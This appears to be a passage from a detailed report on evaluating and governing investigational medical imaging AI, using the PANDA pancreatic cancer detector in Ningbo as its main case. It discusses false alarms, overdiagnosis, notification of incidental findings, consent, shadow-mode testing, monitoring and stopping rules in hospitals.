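This plan is more manageable, but it drops the randomized comparison. Researchers could count cancers that the reports missed, but not tell whether radiologists do better with the tool than without it. The criteria also exclude reports that radiologists wrote without consulting the AI. If the radiologists had already seen the readout, they would have considered and rejected some of the "missed" cancers.

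MedPath's *Research of the Application of Artificial Intelligence Model "PANDA"* lists the separate Hangzhou study. For the Changhai studies, ClinicalTrialsFinder's *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT* gives 5,000 participants, and DecenTrialz gives 400,000. Syfrah names the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, where Qiu was treated, as a site for a PANDA study, apparently the larger one.

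It is unclear which registration covers the 180,000 Ningbo scans. One registered study, with 5,000 people, is far too small. The larger one concerns low-dose CT, while the Ningbo programme analyses chest and abdominal scans that doctors ordered for any reason.

PANDA's legal status in China is also unclear. Chen (2025), in *Alibaba Academy's Cancer Detector Becomes First AI Model*, reports that the FDA gave PANDA a breakthrough designation in April 2025, which does not permit sale. None of the accounts of the Ningbo programme mentions a registration with China's regulator. Yet 陈 (2026), in the LatePost article *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*, reports that public hospitals and the check-up chain Meinian already use the company's multi-cancer screening system. Some of this use may be research, since Meinian is also a site for the low-dose CT study, but routine use would require registration.

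### From 180,000 scans to two dozen cancers

Wang gives all the main figures for Ningbo and counts them from the launch in November 2024, so readers can compare them with one another.

| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scans analysed | Over 180,000 | |
| Alerts | About 1,400 | 0.8% of scans |
| Alerts that doctors judged to need follow-up | About 300 | 21% of alerts |
| Pancreatic cancers | About 24 | 8% of follow-ups, 1.7% of alerts |

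With a specificity of 99.9%, a hospital would expect about 180 false alarms from 180,000 scans. In Ningbo, almost 1,400 alerts did not lead to a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. Some pointed to pancreatitis, an inflammation that may itself need treatment, and some patients may never have come in for tests. The hospital may also use different settings from those in the published study. After doctors reviewed the alerts, about 276 follow-ups without a cancer diagnosis remained, which is much closer to 180. Ningbo's low false-alarm rate is therefore largely due to the doctors' review.

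Other published counts cover different periods. China Daily's *FDA calls Alibaba's AI model for early pancreatic cancer screening a breakthrough* reported in April 2025 that PANDA had found two early cancers that the usual methods missed, among 40,000 people at the hospital. 互联网早读课's *AI对付癌症，已经快进到"看脸"了* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news site, reports eight cancers among a little over 40,000 people. Both could be right if doctors would have found the other six anyway. By early August 2026, according to 陈, the hospital had analysed more than 240,000 scans. Dividing the 1,400 alerts by this later total would understate the alert rate.

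Accounts differ on how many of the two dozen cancers doctors would have missed without PANDA. Wang reports that several of the patients' scans had raised no alarm until the tool flagged them, which suggests that others had. 郜 and 张 describe all 24 cancers as overlooked, and say the 180,000 scans came from a wider area than one hospital. The Times account is probably more reliable because it quotes the doctor in charge, Zhu Kelei. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that some of the tumours in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists.

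The Ningbo figures also leave out cancers that doctors later found in patients with no alert, or with an alert they had dismissed. Without a count of those cancers, nobody can calculate the programme's sensitivity.

Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist who studies early pancreatic cancer, warned Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have gone through fear and invasive tests before learning that they were healthy. Based on the figures, the number could be as high as about 276, but it is probably lower because some had other disease and the hospital couldn't reach everyone. There could still be several healthy people for each cancer.

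### Why longer survival doesn't prove a benefit

Pancreatic cancer is usually fatal because doctors find it late. Jin told 郜 and 张 that 85% of patients survive five years after surgery if the tumour is smaller than a centimetre and has not reached the lymph nodes, compared with 8.5% of all patients with the disease in China. This gap is a strong reason to look earlier, but part of it could exist even if early treatment helped no one.

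One reason is lead-time bias. For example, a man might have a cancer that would cause symptoms in June 2028 and kill him in June 2029. If an algorithm found it in January 2026 and treatment failed, he would still die in June 2029, but his survival after diagnosis would rise from one year to almost three and a half. The main outcome of the separate Hangzhou study listed on MedPath is survival over the three years after diagnosis, so this man would count as a success.

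Slow-growing tumours also stay small for longer, so a scan is more likely to catch them at an early stage. Patients with these tumours tend to live longer whether or not they are screened.

Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which doctors correctly diagnose a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike a false alarm, the finding is confirmed by the laboratory. The patient may believe that screening saved their life, and neither they nor their doctor can know whether it did. Qiu had a neuroendocrine tumour, which is generally less aggressive than ductal adenocarcinoma. Removing it may have saved him, but some small tumours of this kind grow so slowly that doctors monitor them instead of operating.

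Overdiagnosis is less of a concern with invasive ductal adenocarcinoma, because it is so often fatal, than with the other lesions that PANDA finds. Among 16,420 consecutive patients, PANDA found 26 lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit. They included one ductal adenocarcinoma, one neuroendocrine tumour, one cancer that had spread from elsewhere, 13 cysts and six cases of pancreatitis. In 人民网's *早期胰腺癌不易察觉 高危人群宜每年筛查* (2026), Ding Zhen, a specialist at a hospital in Guangzhou, explains that pancreatic cysts are common, that very few become cancerous, and that it is safe to check a cyst of about a centimetre once a year. A patient who insists on having one removed faces a major operation with serious risks.

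Chen describes a 75-year-old woman whose case is hard to classify. She had a CT scan to look for lung disease. The scan did not show her tumour, but PANDA flagged a widened pancreatic duct, which can indicate a blockage. A contrast scan revealed a 1.8-centimetre mass, of which only one millimetre was invasive cancer. Surgery may well have prevented a fatal disease, but nobody knows how fast the tumour would have grown or whether she would have died of something else first.

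The best test would compare deaths among everyone whose scans the tool checked with deaths in a similar group whose scans it didn't. Death counts, unlike survival times measured from diagnosis, don't improve just because a cancer is found earlier. But at 13 cases per 100,000 adults a year, a trial with 200,000 people in each group would have only about 26 cancers a year in each, so even a worthwhile reduction in deaths would take years to distinguish from chance. Until then, it is reasonable to hope that detecting ductal adenocarcinoma early with PANDA benefits patients, but this has not been established.

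### When researchers should tell a patient

Research ethicists debated incidental findings, mostly from brain scans and genetic tests, long before hospitals used AI. The influential *Managing Incidental Findings in Human Subjects Research* (Wolf and colleagues, 2008) recommends that researchers plan for such findings and offer participants those likely to bring a strong net benefit. The most important considerations are whether the finding is valid, how serious it is, whether anyone can do something about it, and whether the patient wants to know.

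Validity is the hardest to establish with an investigational tool. A single PANDA alert in Ningbo had less than a 2% chance of leading to a cancer diagnosis, which is too low to justify telling someone they may have cancer. After a specialist's review, the chance was about 8%, or one in 12, which makes calling the patient easier to justify. The doctor can give the patient those odds and explain that the next test is meant to find out whether they have cancer. A hospital without such figures should tell the patient that it doesn't know the odds.

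Whether a finding is serious and potentially treatable depends on the patient as well as the finding. A possible ductal adenocarcinoma in a fit 60-year-old is serious and potentially treatable. A small cyst in a frail 90-year-old is probably neither, because the patient is unlikely to live long enough for it to matter and may not survive surgery.

Patients' wishes are easiest to respect if someone asks about them before the scan, as part of consent. Even patients who want to know may distrust the hospital when it calls them back. Zhu told Wang that some may refuse to return because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money.

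### Alerts that the treating doctor cannot see

In shadow mode, the research team may be able to see the algorithm's readouts. A researcher could then know that a scan scored high for pancreatic cancer while the patient's own doctor reads a normal report. The patient did not agree to let a stranger withhold that information from their doctor, and may not know it exists.

One solution is to store the software's readouts unseen until the study ends, so that no researcher has to decide whether to act on a finding while it is running. This works when the study lasts a few weeks and the disease changes slowly. It is harder to defend in a year-long study, because an operable pancreatic cancer may have spread by the end, or in an emergency such as the collapsed lungs that Northwestern's hidden flags identified.

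For a serious disease, it is better to have a radiologist outside the research team review the most alarming alerts within a fixed time. This reviewer compares the scan with the signed report and contacts the treating doctor only if the finding appears real and nobody has acted on it. The work is manageable, since Ningbo's 1,400 alerts came to roughly 100 a month.

The reviewer's calls change the patient's care, so the study is no longer purely silent and the IRB needs to approve the arrangement in advance. The researchers can still measure accuracy if they save the original readout and report before anyone calls. They lose some information about what would have happened without the call, but that matters much less than leaving a visible tumour untreated.

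### When a new algorithm reads old scans

PANDA grew partly out of an old scan. Kai Cao told 郜 and 张 that the senior surgeon who supervised his training was diagnosed with advanced pancreatic cancer in 2018. Cao later found a CT scan of the surgeon's lungs, taken 10 months before the diagnosis to look for nodules. The pancreas looked slightly abnormal on it. When PANDA was ready, Cao ran it on the scan, and it flagged the pancreas.

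A hospital can run an algorithm on its whole archive of scans in a few days, but then has to decide what to do with the alerts. Some patients will have died, moved away or already received the diagnosis. Most ductal adenocarcinomas visible on a five-year-old scan will have caused symptoms by now, whereas a cyst or calcium in the heart's arteries may still need attention. It makes sense to start with the most recent scans and check each patient's record before calling.

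Cao and colleagues found the 26 missed lesions by running PANDA on past scans. Doctors had since found eight of them during ordinary care. The team invited the other 18 patients for an MRI during the COVID-19 pandemic, but only one came. That patient had a 1.5-centimetre neuroendocrine tumour, which surgeons removed.

Permanently removing names from scans protects patients' privacy, but it also prevents researchers from contacting a patient if the algorithm finds something unexpected. A hospital can protect patients' privacy and still contact them if someone outside the research team holds the key that links scans to patients.

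### A trial of notification

Notifying people can change their care a great deal. *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Sandhu and colleagues, 2023) reports the NOTIFY-1 trial, which tested this with coronary calcium, the finding in the Mayo Clinic's example of an unrequested score. The researchers ran an algorithm on old chest CT scans at Stanford to find patients who had calcium in their heart arteries but no known heart disease and no prescription for statins, which lower cholesterol. A radiologist reviewed the scans of 194 patients and confirmed the calcium in 173. The researchers randomly assigned these 173 to usual care or to notification, in which both the patient and their primary care doctor received a picture of the calcium and the treatment guidelines.

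| Within six months | Notified | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Statin prescription | 44 of 86 (51.2%) | 6 of 87 (6.9%) |
| Tests for coronary artery disease | 13 of 86 (15.1%) | 2 of 87 (2.3%) |

The trial was too small and too short to show whether notification prevented heart attacks. It also can't separate the effect of telling the patient from that of telling the doctor. But it shows that a finding left in the archive rarely leads to treatment, and that notification leads to more tests as well as more prescriptions.

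Coronary calcium is an easier case than pancreatic cancer. A radiologist can see it on the scan, and the treatment is a cheap pill supported by decades of evidence. A mistaken pancreatic alert leads to further tests and worry, and a correct one may lead to major surgery.

### A workable pathway

Before a hospital switches the tool on, it should plan every step from an alert to a diagnosis. In Ningbo, Zhu and his team review the high-risk scans and call patients in themselves. In the smaller Changhai study, BiotechHunter's *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT* lists an independent review by two radiologists before any recall. Two reviewers make sense for alerts that could lead to a biopsy or surgery. If only one is available, it should be a pancreatic specialist, since general radiologists will struggle most with scans taken without contrast dye.

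The reviewers also need an option for cases where the score is high but they see nothing on the scan. Kai Cao's team is working on software that turns a scan taken without contrast dye into an artificial contrast image, as a visual aid for the doctor. This may help reviewers see what the algorithm responded to, but the artificial image contains no information beyond what is in the original scan. It could also make a false alarm look more convincing, so it cannot replace another test.

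That test should be one that doctors already trust for the pancreas, such as contrast CT, MRI or endoscopic ultrasound, which examines the pancreas through a probe in the stomach. In the United States, it would also provide the independent confirmation that the law requires for the most lightly regulated kind of study. Ding prefers MRI and endoscopic ultrasound for small lesions, according to 人民网. He warns that CA19-9, a common blood marker, can neither rule out cancer nor prove it. MRI is a sensible first test for a doubtful alert because it uses no radiation and requires no needle in the pancreas.

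Some patients will have a normal test and still have cancer too small to see. The newer Hangzhou protocol, described in TrialX's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model "PANDAPro"*, includes up to two years of follow-up for people with apparent false alarms. A hospital should also follow up with patients whose alerts reviewers dismissed without a test, because nobody else will notice if the reviewers were wrong.

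The patient should hear from someone who can answer questions about the finding. For a suspected cancer, that is usually the specialist, who should also tell the doctor who ordered the scan that same day. For coronary calcium, the patient's own doctor is the better choice. One named person should track each alert until a test settles it or the patient declines testing. If the hospital has too few staff to do this, as in Ningbo, it should raise the alert threshold or run the tool on fewer scans. An unanswered alert doesn't help the patient, and the hospital may later have to explain why it did nothing.

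Patients in Ningbo pay nothing extra for the algorithm's analysis, but the follow-up tests cost money. Cao and colleagues put the price of 10 follow-up examinations in Shanghai at $1,264 to $1,685. At those prices, one test for each of Ningbo's 300 follow-ups would cost about $38,000 to $51,000, or roughly $1,600 to $2,100 per cancer found. Prices in the United States would be much higher, and an insurer may refuse to pay for a test prompted only by an unauthorised tool.

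The sponsor of the study should pay for the confirming test, because the patient did not ask for the search and the result helps the sponsor evaluate its product. This would also address the suspicion that the hospital is looking for business. Treatment for a confirmed cancer can then go through the patient's usual insurance, as it would if a radiologist had found the tumour. Before the study begins, patients without insurance need to know how their treatment would be paid for, since some will learn they have a cancer they cannot afford to treat.

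## How do hospitals approve, monitor and stop an investigational tool?

A careful hospital tests an investigational tool on past scans, runs it in shadow mode, and then shows its readouts to a few radiologists before considering general use. An IRB, an AI committee, the radiology department and the IT staff share the decisions. Their evidence is weakest on rare misses, because a year of shadow mode may include too few patients with the disease to measure how often the tool misses it. After launch, the kind of monitoring Mayo Clinic describes quickly detects a tool that has stopped running, but is much less likely to detect one that runs normally and returns wrong readouts.

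### The four stages

The questions an IRB must decide depend mostly on who can see the readouts. Eto, who directs research operations for Mayo's IRB, divides AI studies into three phases in *A Streamlined & Compliant IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

In the exploratory phase, researchers use only past data and have no plan to deploy the software. Approval for that work does not cover validation, so the team must submit a change to its study plan before validation starts. During validation, the team tests the software on new data and keeps the output out of medical records and live clinical systems. In Eto's example, researchers compare a program's classifications of heart and chest ultrasound images with radiologists' assessments, in a department whose machines are new to the program. They store all the program's output on a research server.

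The clinical phase begins once a clinician might see the tool's output before providing the usual care. The IRB or the FDA must then decide how risky the device is. Eto also rules out the least demanding legal route as soon as output enters the medical record, which is stricter than Mass General Brigham's draft guidance.

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, follows validation with a limited trial, full use, an assessment of the tool's value and continuing surveillance. That order suits an authorised product, but a hospital should assess an unauthorised tool's value during the limited trial. Otherwise, full use would expose every patient to the tool's risks before the hospital knew whether it helped.

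No single guideline prescribes the whole process, but a hospital could combine the two schemes as follows.

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence to ask for | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past scans | IRB and radiology department | Accuracy on scans not used in training, for each scanner type and patient group | Poor results in a group the hospital treats |
| Shadow mode | IRB, AI committee and IT | Misses, false alarms and failed runs, against targets set in advance | Wrong images, lost results or a missed target |
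| Limited use | IRB (and the FDA if the risk is significant), AI committee and department | Radiologists' opinions before and after the readout, and their reading times | Radiologists accept wrong readouts, or the tool brings no benefit |
| General use | AI committee and hospital leaders | Results of limited use, a monitoring plan and a legal basis for routine use | A breached stopping rule, a new version or a new scanner |

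The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) issued joint guidance on imaging AI in May 2026. In the text that went to its council, the ACR advises every practice to set up a governance group with at least one imaging physician. The group agrees on measures of acceptable performance before testing begins. It also keeps minutes of its decisions, the risks it has accepted and the conditions for withdrawing a tool.

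Committee members should be impartial, and a tool's developer should not take part in the decision to deploy it. This is difficult for an in-house tool, because the radiologist who built it may be the only person who understands it well. The committee can question that radiologist and then decide without them.

The ACR recommends extra oversight, possibly including IRB review, for AI that the FDA does not regulate, and it includes locally developed models in this group. Classing these models as unregulated could mislead a hospital, because an in-house imaging algorithm is still legally a device and the IRB may be required to review a study of it.

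### What shadow mode can measure

In shadow mode, a hospital learns whether the tool receives the right images, how often it fails to return a result, and how its readouts compare with the signed reports. This can expose problems, such as the network faults in Pennsylvania's liver-fat system, before anyone relies on the tool.

A hospital can measure the false-alarm rate quickly because most patients don't have the disease. If a tool raises false alarms for 5% of 1,000 patients without the disease, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points.

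Measuring the miss rate takes much longer. Suppose a tool flags all 300 patients who have the disease during a shadow study. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct flags would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as roughly 3 divided by *n* when there are no misses in *n* cases.

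The 300 patients must all have the disease, so the number of scans depends on how common it is.

| Share of scans with the disease | Scans needed for 300 cases | Time at 100 scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1% | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | Over 8 years |

These figures assume the tool misses no cases. If it missed one, the hospital would need about 470 cases to support the same claim. Northwestern's hidden pneumothorax program flagged 24 of 33 unexpected cases among nearly 100,000 X-rays. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 55% and 85%.

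A hospital can reach 300 cases sooner by taking scans of confirmed disease from its archive. But those scans may come from older machines, and researchers may have selected unusually clear examples. It makes sense to estimate the miss rate from the archive and use shadow mode to check for false alarms, failed runs and any large drop in performance on current scans.

Hospitals can also run the tool where the disease is more common. Brady and colleagues note that pneumothorax is more frequent among inpatients, so a tool limited to inpatient chest X-rays raises fewer false alarms. The same restriction would shorten a shadow study, but the results would apply only to inpatients.

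The signed report is also an imperfect standard for judging the tool. If the radiologist and the tool both overlook a tumour, the study counts the scan as a correct all-clear. Another radiologist should therefore review a random sample of scans that both called normal as well as the disagreements, because disagreements alone cannot reveal shared misses. The team should also check later diagnoses where it can.

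A shadow study can't show how radiologists react to the readouts, however long it lasts. A tool with a 5% miss rate could be harmless if radiologists still find those cases, or dangerous if they stop looking for them. To find out which, researchers have to show radiologists the readouts, preferably after each radiologist has recorded an opinion. They also need a plan for serious alerts that the research team sees but the treating doctor does not.

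### When patients must consent

FDA rules generally require informed consent for a study of an unauthorised device, even if the study is exempt from most other device rules. Since 22 January 2024, a rule has allowed an IRB to waive or alter consent if it finds that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver
- they could not practicably use data without identifiers, if the study uses identifiable information
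- the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare
- participants will receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

Minimal risk means the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations and tests. Northwestern's study of AI drafts began two months before the rule took effect, when the FDA was already tolerating waivers for minimal-risk studies under a 2017 policy.

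A shadow study often meets these conditions. Patients receive their usual care, so the main risk is to their privacy. Staff would struggle to ask 30,000 people for consent, and those who refused might differ from the rest in ways that distort the results.

A waiver is harder to justify when radiologists can see the readouts. The IRB then has to consider whether a false all-clear could make a radiologist miss something serious. The experiments on wrong readouts suggest it could, even when the radiologist is experienced. A kidney measurement that a radiologist can easily check might still pose minimal risk. The case for minimal risk is weak for a tool that looks for brain bleeds, unless the study has strong protection against missed bleeds.

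Whether it is practical to ask patients for consent also depends on the size of the study. Staff can ask 500 outpatients at check-in when they come for scheduled scans. An unconscious patient with a suspected stroke can't consent, and the separate exception for emergency research is narrow and requires community consultation beforehand. A hospital that wants to test a stroke tool may therefore have to keep the readouts hidden for longer than it would like.

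Consent forms must explain the purpose of the research, its foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and say that taking part is voluntary. For an imaging tool, they should also tell patients that no regulator has authorised it for this use, whether its readout could change their care, and who will contact them about an unexpected finding. A form that says only that a radiologist will read the scan is incomplete if the radiologist will see the tool's readout first.

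If the IRB waives consent, the hospital can still inform patients with a notice in the waiting room or a message with their appointment. The hospital should also offer a way to opt out, because a notice alone does not give patients a choice.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, leaves them considerable discretion over when to tell patients about AI and seek their consent. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops guidance with health systems and technology companies. The document advises hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent where relevant. It covers scheduling software as well as diagnosis, which may explain why its advice is so general. It does not replace the FDA's consent rules for an unauthorised device.

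### Research or quality improvement?

Some hospitals may treat a deployment as quality improvement, meaning work to improve their own care, rather than research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A hospital could argue that an algorithm built for its own patients produces only local knowledge, and that an AI committee can therefore approve it without IRB review.

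This argument has some merit. A hospital doesn't normally need IRB approval to change the order of its worklist, and it would be perverse to require more permission for measuring the effects of a change than for making it without checking. Too much paperwork could also discourage hospitals from collecting the evidence that protects patients.

Eto disagrees when the product is untested, and states that measuring the outcomes of AI software is not quality improvement. The slides follow a federal advisory committee's 2022 view that an AI tool produces generalizable knowledge if its developers intend it for a broader community or for data that nobody has collected yet. Almost any useful imaging algorithm fits that description because it is meant to read future scans.

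In an earlier article for PRIM&R, an organisation for research ethics professionals, Eto described how IRBs had made this mistake. At first they treated AI projects as software development that involved no human subjects. Later, many wrongly exempted them as studies of existing data.

Labeling a study of a device's safety or effectiveness "quality improvement" might take it outside the Common Rule, but it would still fall under the FDA's rules. Under those rules, it can be a device investigation whether or not the knowledge it produces is generalizable.

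The better test is whether the hospital has good evidence that the tool is safe for this use. A hospital that has an authorised bleeding detector and wants to know whether a louder alert shortens the wait for treatment is plausibly doing quality improvement. If the hospital doesn't yet know how many bleeds its own detector misses, it is doing research on its patients, and an IRB should review the plan.

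### What monitoring caught at Mayo Clinic

Mayo began systematic monitoring only in spring 2024. Cook and colleagues report that before then, radiologists often discovered missing results themselves, and waiting for those results delayed their reports. Software now sends daily alerts about technical failures, a weekly email lists how many times each algorithm ran, and a steering committee requires a full review of each algorithm every year.

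The weekly counts revealed two failures. In one, the count for an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain fell to zero. Technologists had renamed the image series it needed, so the routing software no longer recognised the scans. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the routing rules.

Use of a program that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy also fell to zero. The scans still had the expected names, but a change in the hospital's system architecture had stopped them from reaching the algorithm. The doctor who had championed the program pointed out that another model already in use elsewhere could do the job, so the team formally retired the old one. That freed computing capacity and removed the risk that someone would confuse the two.

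A third problem took much longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines the arteries supplying the brain repeatedly produced no result. Imaging specialists then had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised their median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. They filed tickets, but each case looked different.

The annual review for 2024 found that many failures involved scans from new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce very detailed images. The algorithm failed on large images and thin slices, often after running for more than an hour. The scanner type was not itself the cause, because the algorithm processed some of its scans successfully. Mayo stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began developing a new model for the newer scanners.

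The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. A hospital that watched only the average could have concluded that the algorithm was reliable. Counting failures for each scanner would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

### The errors that such monitoring would miss

In all three cases, the algorithm produced no result. Cook and colleagues distinguish these technical failures from algorithmic failures, in which the program finishes but its output is not useful, such as an outline in the wrong place. Mayo relies on people to notice algorithmic failures. For three algorithms, it also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, so the team can measure how much they differ from the originals.

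A bleeding detector that misses small bleeds would still process the expected number of scans on time. Suppose a hospital runs one on 500 head CTs a week. Fifteen of the patients have a bleed, and the tool raises false alarms for 5% of the others. After a scanner upgrade, its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%.

| Each week, on average | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
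| Scans flagged | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Bleeds in signed reports that the tool missed | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The example assumes that radiologists find every bleed. The number of flags barely changes, and it would typically vary by about six from week to week by chance alone. The number of bleeds the tool misses doubles, so searching the signed reports each week for unflagged bleeds would reveal the problem much sooner than counting flags.

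Searching the reports will not reveal a bleed that the radiologist missed by trusting the tool's all-clear, because the report will not mention it. These shared errors are the most dangerous, and they make a poor tool look better than it is. To find them, the hospital has to give a sample of unflagged scans to a radiologist who has seen neither the report nor the tool's readout, or look for patients who return with a bleed.

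Brady and colleagues also suggest watching for large monthly changes in how often the tool reports a finding, or regularly running the tool on a fixed set of difficult cases. The fixed set is useful after a software update, but it can't show the effect of a new scanner, because the test images stay the same. Mayo's system covers part of this gap by sending an alert when images come from an unfamiliar scanner model or have settings outside the usual range. An alert doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, but it gives the hospital a reason to check.

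### When to switch the tool off

A hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, because staff who have come to like a tool may defend it. The ACR advises practices to decide who may take a tool offline. It also suggests considering specific rules for children, such as stopping if the tool repeatedly runs on the wrong paediatric scans or if radiologists keep overriding its results.

Any radiologist on duty should be able to switch off the display at once if even one readout appears in the wrong patient's record, or if radiologists can see even one readout that the study promised to hide. The committee can review the decision the next morning.

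For ordinary misses, the hospital needs a numerical limit, and any limit involves a trade-off. Suppose a tool missed 10% of cases in earlier testing, and the hospital reviews the tool's results after every 50 true cases.

| Stopping rule | Chance of stopping if the miss rate is still 10% | Chance of stopping if it has doubled to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more misses in 50 cases | 12% | 81% |
| 10 or more misses in 50 cases | 2% | 56% |

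The stricter rule would sometimes stop a tool that is working as expected. This is usually acceptable for an investigational tool, because radiologists can read the scans without it while the team investigates. But at 1% prevalence, it takes about 5,000 scans to collect 50 cases, so the hospital also needs faster ways to detect problems.

The strictness of the rule should depend on more than the miss rate. Brady and colleagues recommend asking how likely staff are to notice each kind of error, whether they would correct it, and what would happen to the patient if they did not. A badly drawn kidney outline is easy to see and redraw, so a hospital can tolerate more of those than missed bleeds.

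Stopping a tool can also cause harm. Radiologists who have relied on it for a year may have lost some skill at the task or lack the time to do it. The ACR therefore recommends training people to return to their ordinary work during an outage. Mayo's specialists could still draw arteries by hand, but they needed more than twice as long.

Switching off the tool does not help patients whose scans it has already misread, so the hospital has to identify everyone whose scans the faulty version analyzed and decide which scans to read again.

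### Reporting incidents

In a device study that is not exempt, US rules require the investigator to report serious, unexpected harm associated with the device to the sponsor and the IRB within 10 working days. If the sponsor concludes that the harm poses an unreasonable risk to participants, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of that conclusion and within 15 working days of first hearing about the harm.

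These duties leave a gap because harm counts as unexpected only if the study plan did not already identify its nature, severity and frequency. A missed bleed might not qualify if the plan lists missed bleeds as a known risk, so hospitals should set their own threshold for reporting expected errors to the IRB.

Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to record AI-related harm and near misses in the same system as other safety events. They also encourage confidential reports to an independent body, such as a federally listed patient safety organisation, which can look for patterns across hospitals. Hospitals should also report events involving regulated devices through the FDA's channels.

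Shared reports are most useful for products that many hospitals use. An in-house tool may run at only one hospital, but others can still learn from its failures. Any hospital about to install a photon-counting scanner, for example, could use Mayo's experience with them as a warning.

### Keeping track of versions

Evidence from shadow mode applies to the version the hospital tested. Brady and colleagues describe a commercial breast screening tool whose update substantially changed the recall rate, so its users had to adjust the threshold for flagging a mammogram. Without testing the update locally, a hospital could have called back many more women than it intended, or too few.

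The ACR advises practices to keep an inventory of every tool they have deployed, with its version, intended use, test results and routing rules. Eto lists poor awareness of which AI tools an institution has deployed as a gap in current oversight. The ACR also calls for further training after each new version.

The safest approach is to freeze the version of an investigational tool during each stage. If the team has to change it, the new version should pass the archive tests and run in shadow mode before radiologists see its readouts. A small repair to the routing rules may need only a few days of testing. A retrained model needs a new estimate of its miss rate, because it may fail on scans that the old one handled well. The hospital should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

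Some developers want models that learn continuously from radiologists' corrections. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) warns against unsupervised retraining in health care because it can change a model's behaviour without anyone testing the change. Such retraining would also make a stopping rule based on 50 cases hard to interpret, because the model might change several times over those cases.

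Longo and colleagues also point out that a research team often dissolves when its study ends, leaving a model that nobody maintains. A committee should refuse general use until a named person or department with the time and budget to monitor the tool has agreed to take responsibility for it.

### What accreditation covers

The ACR's council has approved the joint practice parameter, according to SIIM. The parameter is the most detailed current US guidance for radiology, but it is voluntary, and the ACR says it does not intend its parameters to set a legal standard of care.

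ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* links the guidance to ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for imaging sites. The programme relies on organisations' own attestations that they have suitable governance, testing and monitoring, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*. The ACR plans a formal accreditation programme, which its council is expected to approve in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI*.

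The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026. Reviewers may check for written policies on AI use, staff training and support for patient consent (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). In July, the New Jersey network Hackensack Meridian Health announced that it was the first health system to receive the certification (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026).

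The certification does not validate individual tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, so a certified hospital could still run an inaccurate algorithm. The certificate is evidence that the hospital has a process for detecting inaccurate algorithms, but that process helps a patient only if someone follows it for the tool that reads their scan.

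DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, lists what researchers should report about early clinical studies of AI decision support, including the software version, its users, how closely they followed its advice, any errors, and changes to the system during the study. It doesn't define what counts as acceptable performance, but a committee can use it as a checklist before limited use begins, to check that researchers plan to record what they will need to report, such as when users override the software.

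### Hospitals without Mayo's staff

Unlike Mayo, many hospitals don't have engineers, data analysts and imaging specialists who can investigate a failed run. The best available survey suggests that oversight was patchy even for authorised tools. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports answers from 491 hospital respondents, 44% of whom said their hospitals used AI for clinical imaging. Those using FDA-cleared tools described their practices as follows.

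| Practice | Share of hospitals using FDA-cleared tools |
|---|---|
| Tested every tool on images from their own patients | 26% |
| Piloted every tool before wide use | 26% |
| Monitored at set intervals, with defined measures | 31% |
| Monitored periodically or when problems arose | 34% |
| Did no monitoring | 23% |

Pew collected these answers between May and August 2022, so they do not show how hospitals work now. Guidance has improved since then, but hospitals also use more tools. Respondents described their own practices, so the results may make those practices look better than they were. Brady and colleagues cite a separate survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's diagnostic accuracy.

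In-house tools require more monitoring by the hospital than the products in Pew's survey, because there may be no vendor to help. Of the 95 hospitals that reported how they monitored those products, 16% relied on the vendor alone and another 45% shared the work with it.

A small department can do some of this work itself. One person can check the weekly number of runs, compare the tool's flags with the signed reports, and keep the version history in a spreadsheet. The ACR accepts that one person may fill several roles and that a larger health system or regional partner may supply others. It also recommends comparing results with a national registry such as its own Assess-AI.

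Extra staff cannot solve the shortage of cases. A hospital that performs 20 head CTs a day would need about four years to collect 30,000 scans, and it might replace both the scanner and the algorithm in that time. Such a hospital should join a study in which several sites use the same version of the tool and the sponsor pools the results. If it can't, it has little basis for showing radiologists the readouts of a tool that looks for rare, dangerous disease. It should then choose an authorised product with published evidence or do without.
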